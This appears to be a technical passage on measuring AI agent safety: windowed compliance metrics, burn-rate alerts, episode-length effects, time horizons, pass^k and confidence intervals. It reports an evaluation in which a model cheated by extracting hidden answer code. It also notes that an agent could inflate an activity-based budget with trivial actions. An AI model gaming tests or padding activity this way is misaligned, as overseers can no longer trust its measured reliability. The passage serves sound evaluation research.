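MCR(w) = the lowest value of (good service / total service) over all windows of length w

To compute MCR, the evaluator slides a window of length w along the whole log, calculates the share of good service at each position and keeps the lowest. The evaluator repeats this for other lengths, from a minute to a month, and plots the results as a curve. Hauer and colleagues apply MCR to user-uptime but point out that it also works with counts of requests. It works equally well with counts of actions. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a window rule, because MCR records the lowest share rather than whether that share passes.

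The curve normally rises from left to right, because a long window averages the worst moments with better ones. For whole multiples, this is a theorem:

MCR(w) ≤ MCR(kw) for k = 1, 2, 3 …

To prove it, take the worst window of length kw and cut it into k pieces of length w. Piece i contains uᵢ units of good service out of tᵢ in total. The share for the whole window is

a = (u₁ + … + uₖ) / (t₁ + … + tₖ)

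which rearranges to

Σ (uᵢ − a tᵢ) = 0

When a long window is divided into shorter windows of equal length, the share of time the system meets the threshold over the long window is the average of the shares over the shorter ones. At least one shorter window must have a share no higher than that average, so the worst hour of a month is never better than the worst day.

For other lengths, a longer window can have a lower MCR, as happens with A. If the windows move in whole hours, every ten-hour window in A's log contains exactly one violation in 1,000 actions, so MCR is 99.9%. An eleven-hour window can start on one violation and end on the next, which makes two violations in 1,100 actions and lowers MCR to 99.82%.

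Hauer and colleagues prove a limit on such dips. If w′ is longer than kw, then

MCR(w′) ≥ k/(k+1) × MCR(w)

The proof covers the longer window with k shorter ones, some placed against its left end and the rest against its right, leaving a gap between the two groups. There are k + 1 ways to divide the short windows between the ends. When w′ is less than (k+1)w, the gaps from these arrangements don't overlap, so at least one contains no more than 1/(k+1) of the total service. In that arrangement, the short windows cover at least k/(k+1) of the service, and each has a share of good service no lower than MCR(w). The longer window's share is therefore at least k/(k+1) times MCR(w), even if everything in the gap failed. If w′ is at least (k+1)w, more short windows fit and the bound is tighter.

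This guarantee is loose for small k. It shows only that A's eleven-hour figure must be above 49.95%. To avoid the problem, the authors advise using window lengths that are multiples of each other, such as powers of two.

Hauer and colleagues compare Google Drive with Hangouts, Google's chat service, over a month in which both had an availability of 99.972%. (Google rescaled the figures to keep the real ones secret but preserved the shapes of the curves.) The curve for Hangouts had a sharp bend, or knee, at about four hours, because one four-hour episode caused much of its lost availability. The curve for Drive had no clear knee, because its losses came from short failures throughout the month. Fixing the cause of that one episode would bring Hangouts above 99.972%, while Drive would keep losing availability every month until engineers found the cause of its short failures.

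The curves for A and B differ in the same way. These are the values for windows that move in whole hours:

| Worst window of this length | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 99% | 28% |
| Day | 99.88% | 97% |
| Week | 99.90% | 99.57% |
| Month | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A's curve is nearly flat, so its worst day is much like any other day. B's curve rises steeply as the window shortens. Its shape shows a single burst, because once the window is longer than the burst, making it ten times as long cuts the share of violations to a tenth. B's operator could hide the burst by publishing only the monthly value instead of the whole curve.

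An operator needs only the number of actions and violations in each minute to compute MCR for any window of a minute or longer. Google took about a year to introduce MCR across its office applications, and spent most of that time deciding which user operations should count. An operator who wanted to use it for safety would have to put similar effort into defining violations.

MCR is uninformative when windows are very short. If each window holds a single action, every log that contains a violation has an MCR of 0%, so A and B would look equally bad. Longer windows can have the same problem if traffic is uneven. An agent that takes two actions at four in the morning and gets one wrong scores 50% for that hour. That may be its worst hour of the month, even if it made 30 mistakes in a thousand actions at noon. The operator can require a minimum number of actions per window, and should state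 that number.

A higher curve also does not mean a safer agent. Brief, regular failures are a nuisance for users of a web service because trying again usually works, but trying again does not undo a leaked password. A's curve is above B's at every length short of a month, but each system committed 72 violations, and the curves don't show how harmful any of them were. B's curve does show that someone could have prevented most of its violations by stopping it early in hour 350, an opportunity A's operator never had.

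### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window starts and ends at set times, such as midnight. A rolling window always ends now and covers a set length of time, such as the past 24 hours. With fixed windows, the result can depend on where the boundaries fall.

Suppose an operator judges B in two-day windows and allows violations in at most 1% of actions. All 72 violations fall inside one window of 4,800 actions, so that window fails with a rate of 1.5%, and B scores 14 out of 15, or 93.3%. If the operator had started the clock at a different hour, a boundary could have split the burst into two groups of 36. Each window would then have a rate of 0.75%, and B would score 100%. A rolling window avoids this problem because at some point it contains the whole burst, but it also counts the same burst many times. If a 24-hour window moves forward an hour at a time, B's one bad hour appears in 24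 overlapping windows, which are not independent evidence.

Operators make the same choice for the longer period over which they add up the error budget. Google Cloud calls this the compliance period and lets users choose a calendar period or a rolling one of up to 30 days. With a calendar month, the budget resets in full on the first of the month, even if there was a massive incident the day before, as Ewerlof points out in *SLO Compliance Period*. Google prefers rolling periods because users don't forget an outage when the month ends, but calendar periods fit better with business planning.

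Google also recommends using a window with a whole number of weeks. A 30-day period can include four weekends or five, so a service that behaves differently at weekends can appear to improve or decline only because the number of weekends changed. Google usually uses a rolling four-week period, with weekly summaries for deciding what to fix first and quarterly reports for planning projects.

A rolling budget can fall or recover without any change in the service's performance, because old requests drop out of the period. Coralogix illustrates this with a 28-day budget and a burst of 40 failed requests that follows a large spike in successful traffic. While the spike is still in the period, it dilutes the failures, and 74.8% of the budget remains. By day 49 the spike has dropped out but the failures have not, and only 22.5% remains. On day 50 the failures drop out too, and the budget returns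 to 100%.

This is merely confusing on a dashboard, but it has larger consequences under the scheme that Telukunta and colleagues propose, in which an agent's autonomy grows and shrinks with its remaining budget. Suppose A and B continue as they did in the first month, except that B has no more bursts. With a calendar month, A gets its full budget back on the first of every month and uses it gradually. With a rolling 30 days, A always has exactly 72 violations in the window and no remaining budget, so its autonomy never expands. B regains its full budget about 15 days after its burst under the calendar rule and 30 days after it under the rolling rule. Neither rule requires anyone to find out what went wrong in hour 350. An operator could avoid this by requiring a repair, as well as the passage of time, before autonomy is restored.

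More traffic can also increase the budget. When Google Cloud calculates a request-based budget over a calendar period, it extrapolates the total number of requests from the traffic so far, so a rise in activity increases the remaining budget. If an agent's autonomy depended on that budget, more activity would mean more autonomy, which could lead to more activity. The extra actions need not be useful, since ten thousand trivial file reads would add ten violations to the budget at a 99.9% target. Counting clean hours instead of actions removes this incentive because each hour counts once, however many actions the agent takes.

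The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Measurement Windows* recommends rolling windows of 7, 30 and 90 days for the department's software services. The 30-day window is used to judge whether a service has met its target, and the 90-day window shows the trend. The 7-day window serves as an early warning and has a stricter threshold, such as 99.95% when the target is 99.9%. That stricter threshold allows 8 violations a week. A has 16 or 17, so it would always be below the threshold. B would be below it for the seven days after its burst and above it the rest of the time.

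### Alerts that combine a short and a long window

Reports can be monthly, but an operator who wants to interrupt a burst needs to hear about it within minutes. A single window doesn't work well for this. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target over 30 days. If an alert sounds whenever the error rate over the past ten minutes reaches 0.1%, engineers could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target. If the alert uses the past 36 hours instead, it sounds just over two minutes into a complete outage but continues for another 36 hours, long after engineers have fixed the fault.

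Google's solution starts from the *burn rate*, which is how fast a service is using up its error budget compared with the steady pace that would exhaust it exactly at the end of the period. For a 99.9% target, an error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1. A complete outage is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the month's budget in 43 minutes. An alert sounds only if the burn rate is above a limit in both a long window and a short one. The long window establishes that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short window that it is still going on. Google suggests making the short window one twelfth as long as the other, and gives these starting values:

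| Response | Burn rate above | Long window | Short window | Budget used in the long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert an engineer at once | 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% |
| Alert an engineer at once | 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% |
| Open a ticket for the next working day | 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% |
| Open a ticket for the next working day | 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% |

The alerts in the lower rows catch problems that use up the budget too slowly to trigger the first. If the only alert were for a burn rate of 36 over an hour, a service could have a burn rate of 35 and use up the month's budget in 20.5 hours without triggering it.

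Under these rules, two violations among an hour's 100 actions would trigger an alert, because a burn rate of 14.4 corresponds to violations in 1.44% of actions. If B's violations were spread evenly through hour 350, the second would come within about two minutes. An engineer who stopped the agent within ten minutes of the alert would prevent about 80% of the burst, whereas the daily budget check described earlier would have prevented none of it.

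A would never cause an urgent alert, because its burn rate peaks at 10 over one hour and 1.7 over six hours. It would exceed the threshold in the last row of the table, since some three-day windows contain eight violations instead of seven, which is a burn rate of 1.1. A would therefore trigger a ticket about every ten hours, which is a reasonable response to a slow, steady fault that can't be interrupted but should be investigated.

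The method works poorly for an agent that acts rarely. In Google's example, a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% target, so one failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and sets off an urgent alert. Google's suggested remedies include sending artificial traffic, combining several small services and lowering the target. Artificial traffic reintroduces dilution, because successful test requests can hide a problem that affects only real users. Lowering the target too far can disable the alert. At a 90% target, a complete outage uses 1.4% of the month's budget in an hour, so an alert that requires 2% in that time can never go off.

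A complete outage exhausts the monthly error budget for a 99.999% target in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems have collected the data. Google sees only one defence, making a complete outage very unlikely, for instance by releasing each change to 1% of users first. A failure that affects only those users takes 43 minutes to exhaust the budget. An operator can introduce a new model or prompt in the same way.

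All of these alerts fire only after a rate has built up. That suits page loads, where one failure means little. If a single violation would be serious, as when an agent deletes a customer's database, the operator needs an alert for the event itself. Coralogix likewise advises its customers to use direct alerts for critical failures and to keep the error budget for long-term reporting.

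## Test episodes: the effect of length and repetition

Alerts help only once an agent is in use. Before release, testers judge complete episodes, and the number of steps in an episode affects the result much as the length of a window does. Testers can also give the agent the same task again, which is rarely possible with a live log.

### The geometric law

Suppose an agent has the same chance ε of committing a violation at every step, whatever happened before. The chance that all T steps of an episode are clean is then

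P(clean episode) = (1 − ε)^T

This *geometric law* is the step-by-step version of the formula exp(−λw) for windows. It gives these shares of clean episodes:

| Steps in the episode | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 1,000 | ε = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.004% |

An agent with one violation per thousand steps passes 99% of ten-step tests but only 37% of thousand-step jobs. To pass 99.9% of hundred-step tests, it would need a rate of about one violation per 100,000 steps.

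The law assumes equal risk at every step and independence between steps. Unequal risk often makes little difference. Two steps that each carry a 10% risk leave 81% of episodes clean, while a safe step followed by one with a 20% risk leaves 80%. Dependence can matter much more. For two steps,

P(both clean) = (1 − ε)² + c

where c is the covariance of the two violations, which is positive if they tend to happen in the same episodes. Positive dependence therefore raises the clean share, for the same reason that clustering raises the share of clean windows.

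Whatever the dependence, the clean share can't fall below 1 − εT, because every failed episode contains at least one violation. A and B both have an ε of 1 in 1,000, and cutting their logs into episodes of consecutive actions gives very different results:

| Actions per episode | Lowest possible | Geometric law | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.0% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 90.5% | 90% | 99.86% |
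| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 0% | 98.6% |

A is at the minimum in every row because each of its violations occurs in a different episode. An evaluator who knew only ε could not have predicted whether nearly all or none of the thousand-action episodes would be clean.

### Two studies of task length

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the geometric law on ten models with public weights. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by how long a person would take: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). Each model tried every task three times under each of two control programs, producing 23,392 completed episodes. With the simpler program, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very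 long.

To apply the law, Khanal and colleagues treat a medium task as having twice as many steps as a short one, and a long task as having four times as many. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so under the law it should have solved 0.758⁴ = 33% of the long ones, but it solved 22%. Mistral Nemo should have solved 29% of the medium tasks but solved 12%. They conclude that most models' success rates fall faster with task length than the law predicts.

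Their full results support this less well than the two examples do. With the same multiples, six of the ten models fall below the law on medium tasks (one by only 0.2 percentage points), but only two do on long tasks. Measuring length in human time would reverse the finding. The very long tasks take a person at least 24 times as long as the short ones. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of the short tasks, so under the law it should have solved at most about 17% of the very long ones, but it solved 79.8%.

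Khanal and colleagues attribute the fast decay to errors that cause further errors. This can't be right if the average risk per step stays the same, because positive dependence raises the share of error-free runs. The derivation in their appendix gets the sign of this effect wrong. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks have harder steps. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues see these early failures as a sign of dependent errors, but an agent that fails so early has had little time to build on its own mistakes. The test software also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which by itself could lower success on long tasks.

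The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 on short software engineering tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

Length also changed the ranking. GLM-4.5 Air came first on short tasks and fourth on very long ones. Testers can easily miss such changes. In a trial run, three models on free accounts reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The main study used paid access instead.

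*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids much of the uncertainty about difficulty by using artificial tasks in which only the number of steps changes. In one, the agent tracks several account balances. In another, it repeatedly edits a short string. In the most realistic one, it follows a hidden chain of links and must call a tool to find each next link. Nine models produced 10,664 runs, and a simulator checked every answer exactly. The geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

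The chain task fits the law less well. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with 2 or 4 links, 87% of runs with 8 and 13% of runs with 16. If the risk per step were constant, a success rate of 87% at 8 links would imply about 75% at 16. Each figure in this part of the study is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs, but the gap between 75% and 13% is large.

Mittal also reports that risk rises during a run. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This is weak evidence of a rising *hazard*, which is the probability that a system fails at the next step if it has not failed already. Mittal's agents rarely recovered from an error, so many of the later steps came from runs that had already gone wrong, and accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. To measure the hazard, an evaluator has to take only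 the runs that have had no errors by each step and count how many of them fail at the next.

The study's projections for longer tasks are also doubtful. Mittal projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100 steps, and says these figures follow from the geometric law with an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The projections would require a reliability of about 0.90 per step at 8 steps and about 0.986 at 100 steps, so no single value produces both.

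Mittal tested whether the growing amount of text caused the decay by giving the agents the same number of operations with a shortened history. Success fell faster than it had with the full history. When the agents received all the operations in one message, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as before. This suggests that evaluators should measure the length of a task in dependent steps, and that an operator who trims an agent's history to save money may make it less reliable.

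*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers a formal test of whether risk stays the same. It sorts the steps of recorded runs into types, such as planning or reading a tool's output, and estimates the chance of moving from each type to every other type, to success or to failure. It then checks whether a single set of chances fits the runs from beginning to end. If one set does not fit, the evaluator should divide the log before pooling the counts. The fit was good on seven controlled sets of runs, but the paper leaves the raw logs of two widely used benchmarks to future work.

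### From task errors to safety violations

Neither study measured safety. In 21% of Mittal's runs, for example, the agent gave a response that the software couldn't read as a valid action, which is a task error rather than a safety violation.

The risk of either kind of failure compounds with each step, so a report of either needs to state the number of steps. The clean share is more predictable than the success rate in that it can only fall as a set of runs continues, because an episode with a violation has failed for good. Task success can rise with length if the longer tasks happen to suit the agent better, as it did between the long and very long tasks in Khanal and colleagues' study.

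The measured error rates for task steps can't be used to estimate how often an agent breaks safety rules. An average reliability of 0.61 means that about four steps in ten go wrong, and nobody would deploy an agent that broke a safety rule that often. Better task performance can also lead to more violations. An agent that gives up at the third step fails its task but has only three chances to break a rule, while one that works for another 200 steps may finish the task and delete something it shouldn't have touched.

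The studies also don't show when violations are likely to happen. An agent might break a rule early, when it chooses its approach, or late, after the permitted methods have failed. Testers can find out by recording the step at which the first violation occurs in each episode. They also need episodes as long as those in real use. Khanal and colleagues, for instance, limited episodes to at most 70 steps, so their tests would miss most violations by an agent that usually goes wrong after 200.

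### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses the same kind of curve in the other direction. It fixes a success rate and reports the task length at which an AI model reaches it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

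log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task of human length t. The *50% time horizon* is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 0.8.

The calculation does not use the model's own working time. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR typically has about four engineers attempt each of its 228 software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian also find that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

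An evaluator can calculate horizons for safety by replacing the success rate with the share of clean episodes and human time with the number of actions:

| Share of clean episodes | Geometric law | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 693 actions | 500 | 36,000 |
| 80% | 223 actions | 200 | 14,400 |
| 99% | 10 actions | 10 | 720 |

A and B have the same rate of violations, but B's horizons are 72 times as long because all its violations fall in a single episode.

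Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that METR's curves could come from a constant hazard, so that the 50% horizon would be a half-life like that of a radioactive atom. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it was only a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal in favour of a more flexible curve:

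S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S is the chance of success and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls with length if k is below 1. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

Success rates can fall as tasks get longer even if risk does not accumulate during the task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, just as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. The chance of success is then h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of h, which is closer to METR's data than the third that a constant hazard predicts.

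The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that safety requires. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours. Its 99% horizon is about nine minutes with a constant hazard, six minutes with the chess-like formula and half a minute with Ord's later curve at k = 0.6. METR's paper says that its limited set of tasks doesn't allow confident measurements even at 95%, so the data can't show which curve is right. Ord also considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

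The definition of failure can matter just as much. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same control program. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which treats cheating as failure, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

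The highest figure comes from counting episodes that used forbidden methods as successes, so a longer horizon could reflect more frequent rule-breaking. In a safety metric, an episode with cheating is a failure if the safety rules cover the method used. Dropping such episodes would be the worst choice because it would remove violations that the metric should count.

### Repeating the same task

An agent with a 90% success rate could be solving the same 90% of tasks every time, or solving each task on 90% of its attempts. Testers distinguish these cases by running each task several times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a high pass@k with a low pass^k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

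For safety, pass^k is the relevant measure, because one clean run doesn't make up for a harmful one. If every run of a task has the same independent chance p of being clean, then

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9, the chance of eight clean runs in a row is 0.9⁸ = 0.43.

An average over many tasks usually gives a higher figure. Suppose half the tasks have p = 1 and half have p = 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but pass^8 is (1 + 0.168)/2 = 0.58. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and one always fails, pass^8 is 0.9. For two runs, the size of the difference is exact:

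average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

For larger k, the curve p^k bends upwards, so the tangent-line argument for windows with varying rates applies here too.

Results from real agents show the same pattern. In figures that Khanal and colleagues quote, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of a set of retail tasks on a single try and 25% on all eight tries, although 0.61⁸ is only 2%. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each task:

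| Task group | Average success rate | Cube of the average | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 39.6% | 6% | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| Middle | 28.5% | 2% | 6 of 41 (15%) |
| Hardest | 13.7% | 0.3% | 1 of 34 (3%) |

Even within a group, some tasks were much easier for the agent than others, so cubing its average success rate would greatly understate its consistency. However, in the easiest group the agent solved 18 of the 32 tasks at least once, and more than half of those 18 successes were not repeatable.

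A's log can illustrate both extremes. If each hour counts as one run, 90% of A's runs are clean. If A worked through ten tasks in rotation, every violation happened on the tenth task, and pass^8 is 90%. If A instead ran each of 72 tasks ten times in a row, every task had one bad run in ten, and pass^8 is 20%. Withdrawing one task could remove all the violations in the first case, but only one violation in the second. B scores 98.9% under either arrangement.

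The 20% comes from the usual way of estimating pass^k. If c of a task's m runs succeeded, the evaluator calculates what share of all possible selections of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With nine clean runs out of ten and k = 8, this is 9/45 = 20%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that observed rates differ between tasks partly because of chance, and raising them to a power treats this noise as a real difference in difficulty. If a task has a true success rate of 50% and a tester runs it twice, for example, the square of the observed rate averages 37.5% instead of 25%.

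The threshold for a successful run can also affect how models rank. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, counts a task towards pass^3 only if its lowest score in three runs is at least 0.75. Raising that threshold to 0.80 hardly changed the ranking. At 0.90, the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.74, so roughly one pair of models in eight changed places, assuming no ties.

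Repeated runs also help determine whether risk rises or falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a time-horizon curve can't determine this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk at every step and half carry 10%. The average success rate is 63% at 10 steps, 47% at 20 and 34% at 40. A constant risk fitted to the 10-step figure would predict 39% at 20 steps and 15% at 40, so someone might conclude that agents become safer as they go on, although the risk never changes within any task. Ord's value of 0.6 could come from such a mixture.

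Zhao's test compares two runs of a task with one run of a task twice as long. If each task has its own constant hazard, the chance that both shorter runs succeed equals the chance that the longer run succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the longer run is riskier than the first, so the two shorter runs are more likely to both succeed. In an earlier analysis that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one success, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

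This points to a rising hazard, as do Zhao's own results. None of the main analyses of METR's data found clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for all five leading models are evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The results from the newer release are less clear. Most of its leading models gave the same result, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

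The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent, but runs that share a server fault or other conditions may fail together. Zhao therefore compares runs from different batches where possible, but this can't remove a cause that all the batches share. Even a correct result could mean either that errors build up during a task or that the difficulty for an AI model grows faster than the time a human needs. To tell these apart, testers would have to run the same task at several lengths, several times each.

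## Estimating the fraction from limited and imperfect data

B had one burst of violations during the month. In another month with the same model and users, it might have had none or three, and its clean fraction would have been different even though the agent was the same. A claim about the agent, rather than about one month of its log, needs an estimate of the long-run fraction and a range of values that fit the data.

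### Intervals for independent windows

Suppose each of n windows fails with the same chance q, whatever happened in the others. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution:

P(x failures) = C(n, x) qˣ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The natural estimate of q is q̂ = x/n. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is √(q(1 − q)/n).

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it works badly when failures are few. The industrial agent in *Beyond Component Testing* made 2 unsafe recommendations out of 25. The estimate is 8%, but the textbook interval runs from −3% to 19%, and a rate can't be negative. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It takes each possible q, works out the standard error that this q implies, and keeps q if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With z = 1.96, the ends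 of the interval are

(q̂ + z²/2n ± z √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 unsafe recommendations out of 25, this gives an interval of 2.2% to 25%, which only just excludes the 2% limit in that example. A direct binomial calculation suggests the evidence is even weaker, because an agent exactly at the limit would make two or more unsafe recommendations in about 9% of batches of 25. The batch failed, but it is weak evidence that the agent's long-run rate is above the limit.

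An evaluator who has seen no failures can still set an upper limit on q. The chance of n clean windows in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean windows, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that q is below about 1%.

### What a 99.9% claim costs

To claim with 95% confidence that a system meets its safety threshold in at least 99.9% of windows, an evaluator needs to observe 2,995 windows without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05.

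| Claim | Clean windows needed | If windows are hours | If windows are days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 12 days | 10 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 125 days | 8.2 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 3.4 years | 82 years |

One failure raises the number of windows required for 99.9% to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. An evaluator who wants to allow for failures has to choose the longer test in advance.

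Good agents can also easily fail the test. An agent with a true clean fraction of exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 windows without a failure. An agent has an even chance if it fails in about one window in 4,300, and a 95% chance if it fails in about one in 58,000.

Hourly windows require less observation time in the table because 99.9% of hours is a much weaker claim than 99.9% of days. If hours are independent, the daily claim requires 99.9958% of hours to be clean. Demonstrating that takes about 71,900 clean hours, or 8.2 years, the same as with daily windows. Dividing the same log into shorter windows therefore adds no evidence about the rate of violations.

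If the hourly windows are not independent, the evaluator has even less evidence than the same number of independent windows would provide. For example, if one faulty prompt would cause failures in every hour of a day, that day's 24 windows give little more evidence than a single observation.

A hundred copies could collect 2,995 agent-hours in about 30 hours, but their failures might not be independent, because the copies would share a model, a prompt and probably a server. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A 30-hour test would also miss a fault that appears only on the first of the month or after two weeks of accumulated memory, however many copies took part.

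### Counting dependent observations

A rough correction for dependence replaces the number of observations with a smaller *effective sample size*. If the observations come in clusters of m, and any two in the same cluster have correlation ρ, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each and finds a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task. The 1,000 runs then give about as much information as 182 independent runs. Running each task 100 times would raise this only to 198, and no number of repetitions could raise it above 200, so adding new tasks would help much more.

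The interval for A depends heavily on whether its 720 hours are independent runs. If they are, the Wilson interval for the share of clean hours is 87.6% to 92.0%. But if A rotated through ten tasks and failed only on the tenth, the evaluator has seen just ten tasks, one of them bad, and the interval for the wider set of tasks they came from is 60% to 98%.

Overlapping windows can also make an interval too narrow. B's month contains 30 separate days, one of them bad, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 17% for the share of bad days. If the evaluator treats all 697 hourly positions of a rolling 24-hour window as independent, the interval shrinks to between 2.3% and 5.1%, even though the data are the same.

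B's burst has a larger effect on the share of actions. If actions were independent, 72 violations in 72,000 would put the long-run rate between 0.079% and 0.126% for both A and B. This range is far too narrow for B, because all 72 violations probably had one cause. Seeing a single burst in a month is compatible with anything from one burst in about three years to one every five or six days. If every burst contains 72 violations, B's long-run rate could be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.56%.

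Evaluators can often avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, uses this *cluster bootstrap*. It treats each paper as a cluster because pairs of reviews of the same paper are related. The procedure draws 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For an agent, the cluster could be a task, a user or a day.

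The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of events. If the evaluator resampled B's 30 days, about 36% of the resampled months would contain no burst, and very few would contain more than three. The resulting interval would run from 0% to 0.3%, although a single observed burst can't rule out a rate of 0.5%.

### The self-driving record

One sign of dependence is *overdispersion*, in which counts vary more from period to period than they would if events were independent. Pan and colleagues looked for it in the public record of self-driving car tests in California, where companies report disengagements, the events in which a car leaves autonomous mode. The data come from DR-AIR, a public repository that Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) set up because companies rarely share reliability data. The dataset covers 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019,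 along with the miles driven.

Pan and colleagues modelled each company's monthly count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for independent events:

expected events in month t = miles driven × exp(a + bt)

A negative b means that disengagements per mile are falling. They then compared the scatter in the data with what the model predicts:

φ = Σ ((observed − expected)² / expected) / degrees of freedom

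The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of fitted values. If events are independent, the dispersion parameter φ is about 1. When φ is larger, the analyst multiplies the standard errors by √φ, which is called the quasi-Poisson method.

| Company | Events | Per 1,000 miles | b | φ | Standard error of b after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
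| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Waymo's estimate of −0.021 means a fall of about 2% a month, which would add up to roughly 40% over two years. The evidence for this fall was borderline even before the correction, when the estimate was only 1.9 times its standard error. The correction raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The 95% interval now runs from a monthly fall of about 5% to a monthly rise of about 1%, so the data don't establish any improvement. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo would be to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear downward trends after the correction.

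The table also illustrates the need for exposure. Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile.

A quasi-Poisson model widens the interval but doesn't explain the extra variation, which Pan and colleagues suggest could come from busy months, changes in the fleet or different routes. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over. DR-AIR has no comparable log for language-model agents, so nobody can yet use it to estimate how overdispersed their violations are.

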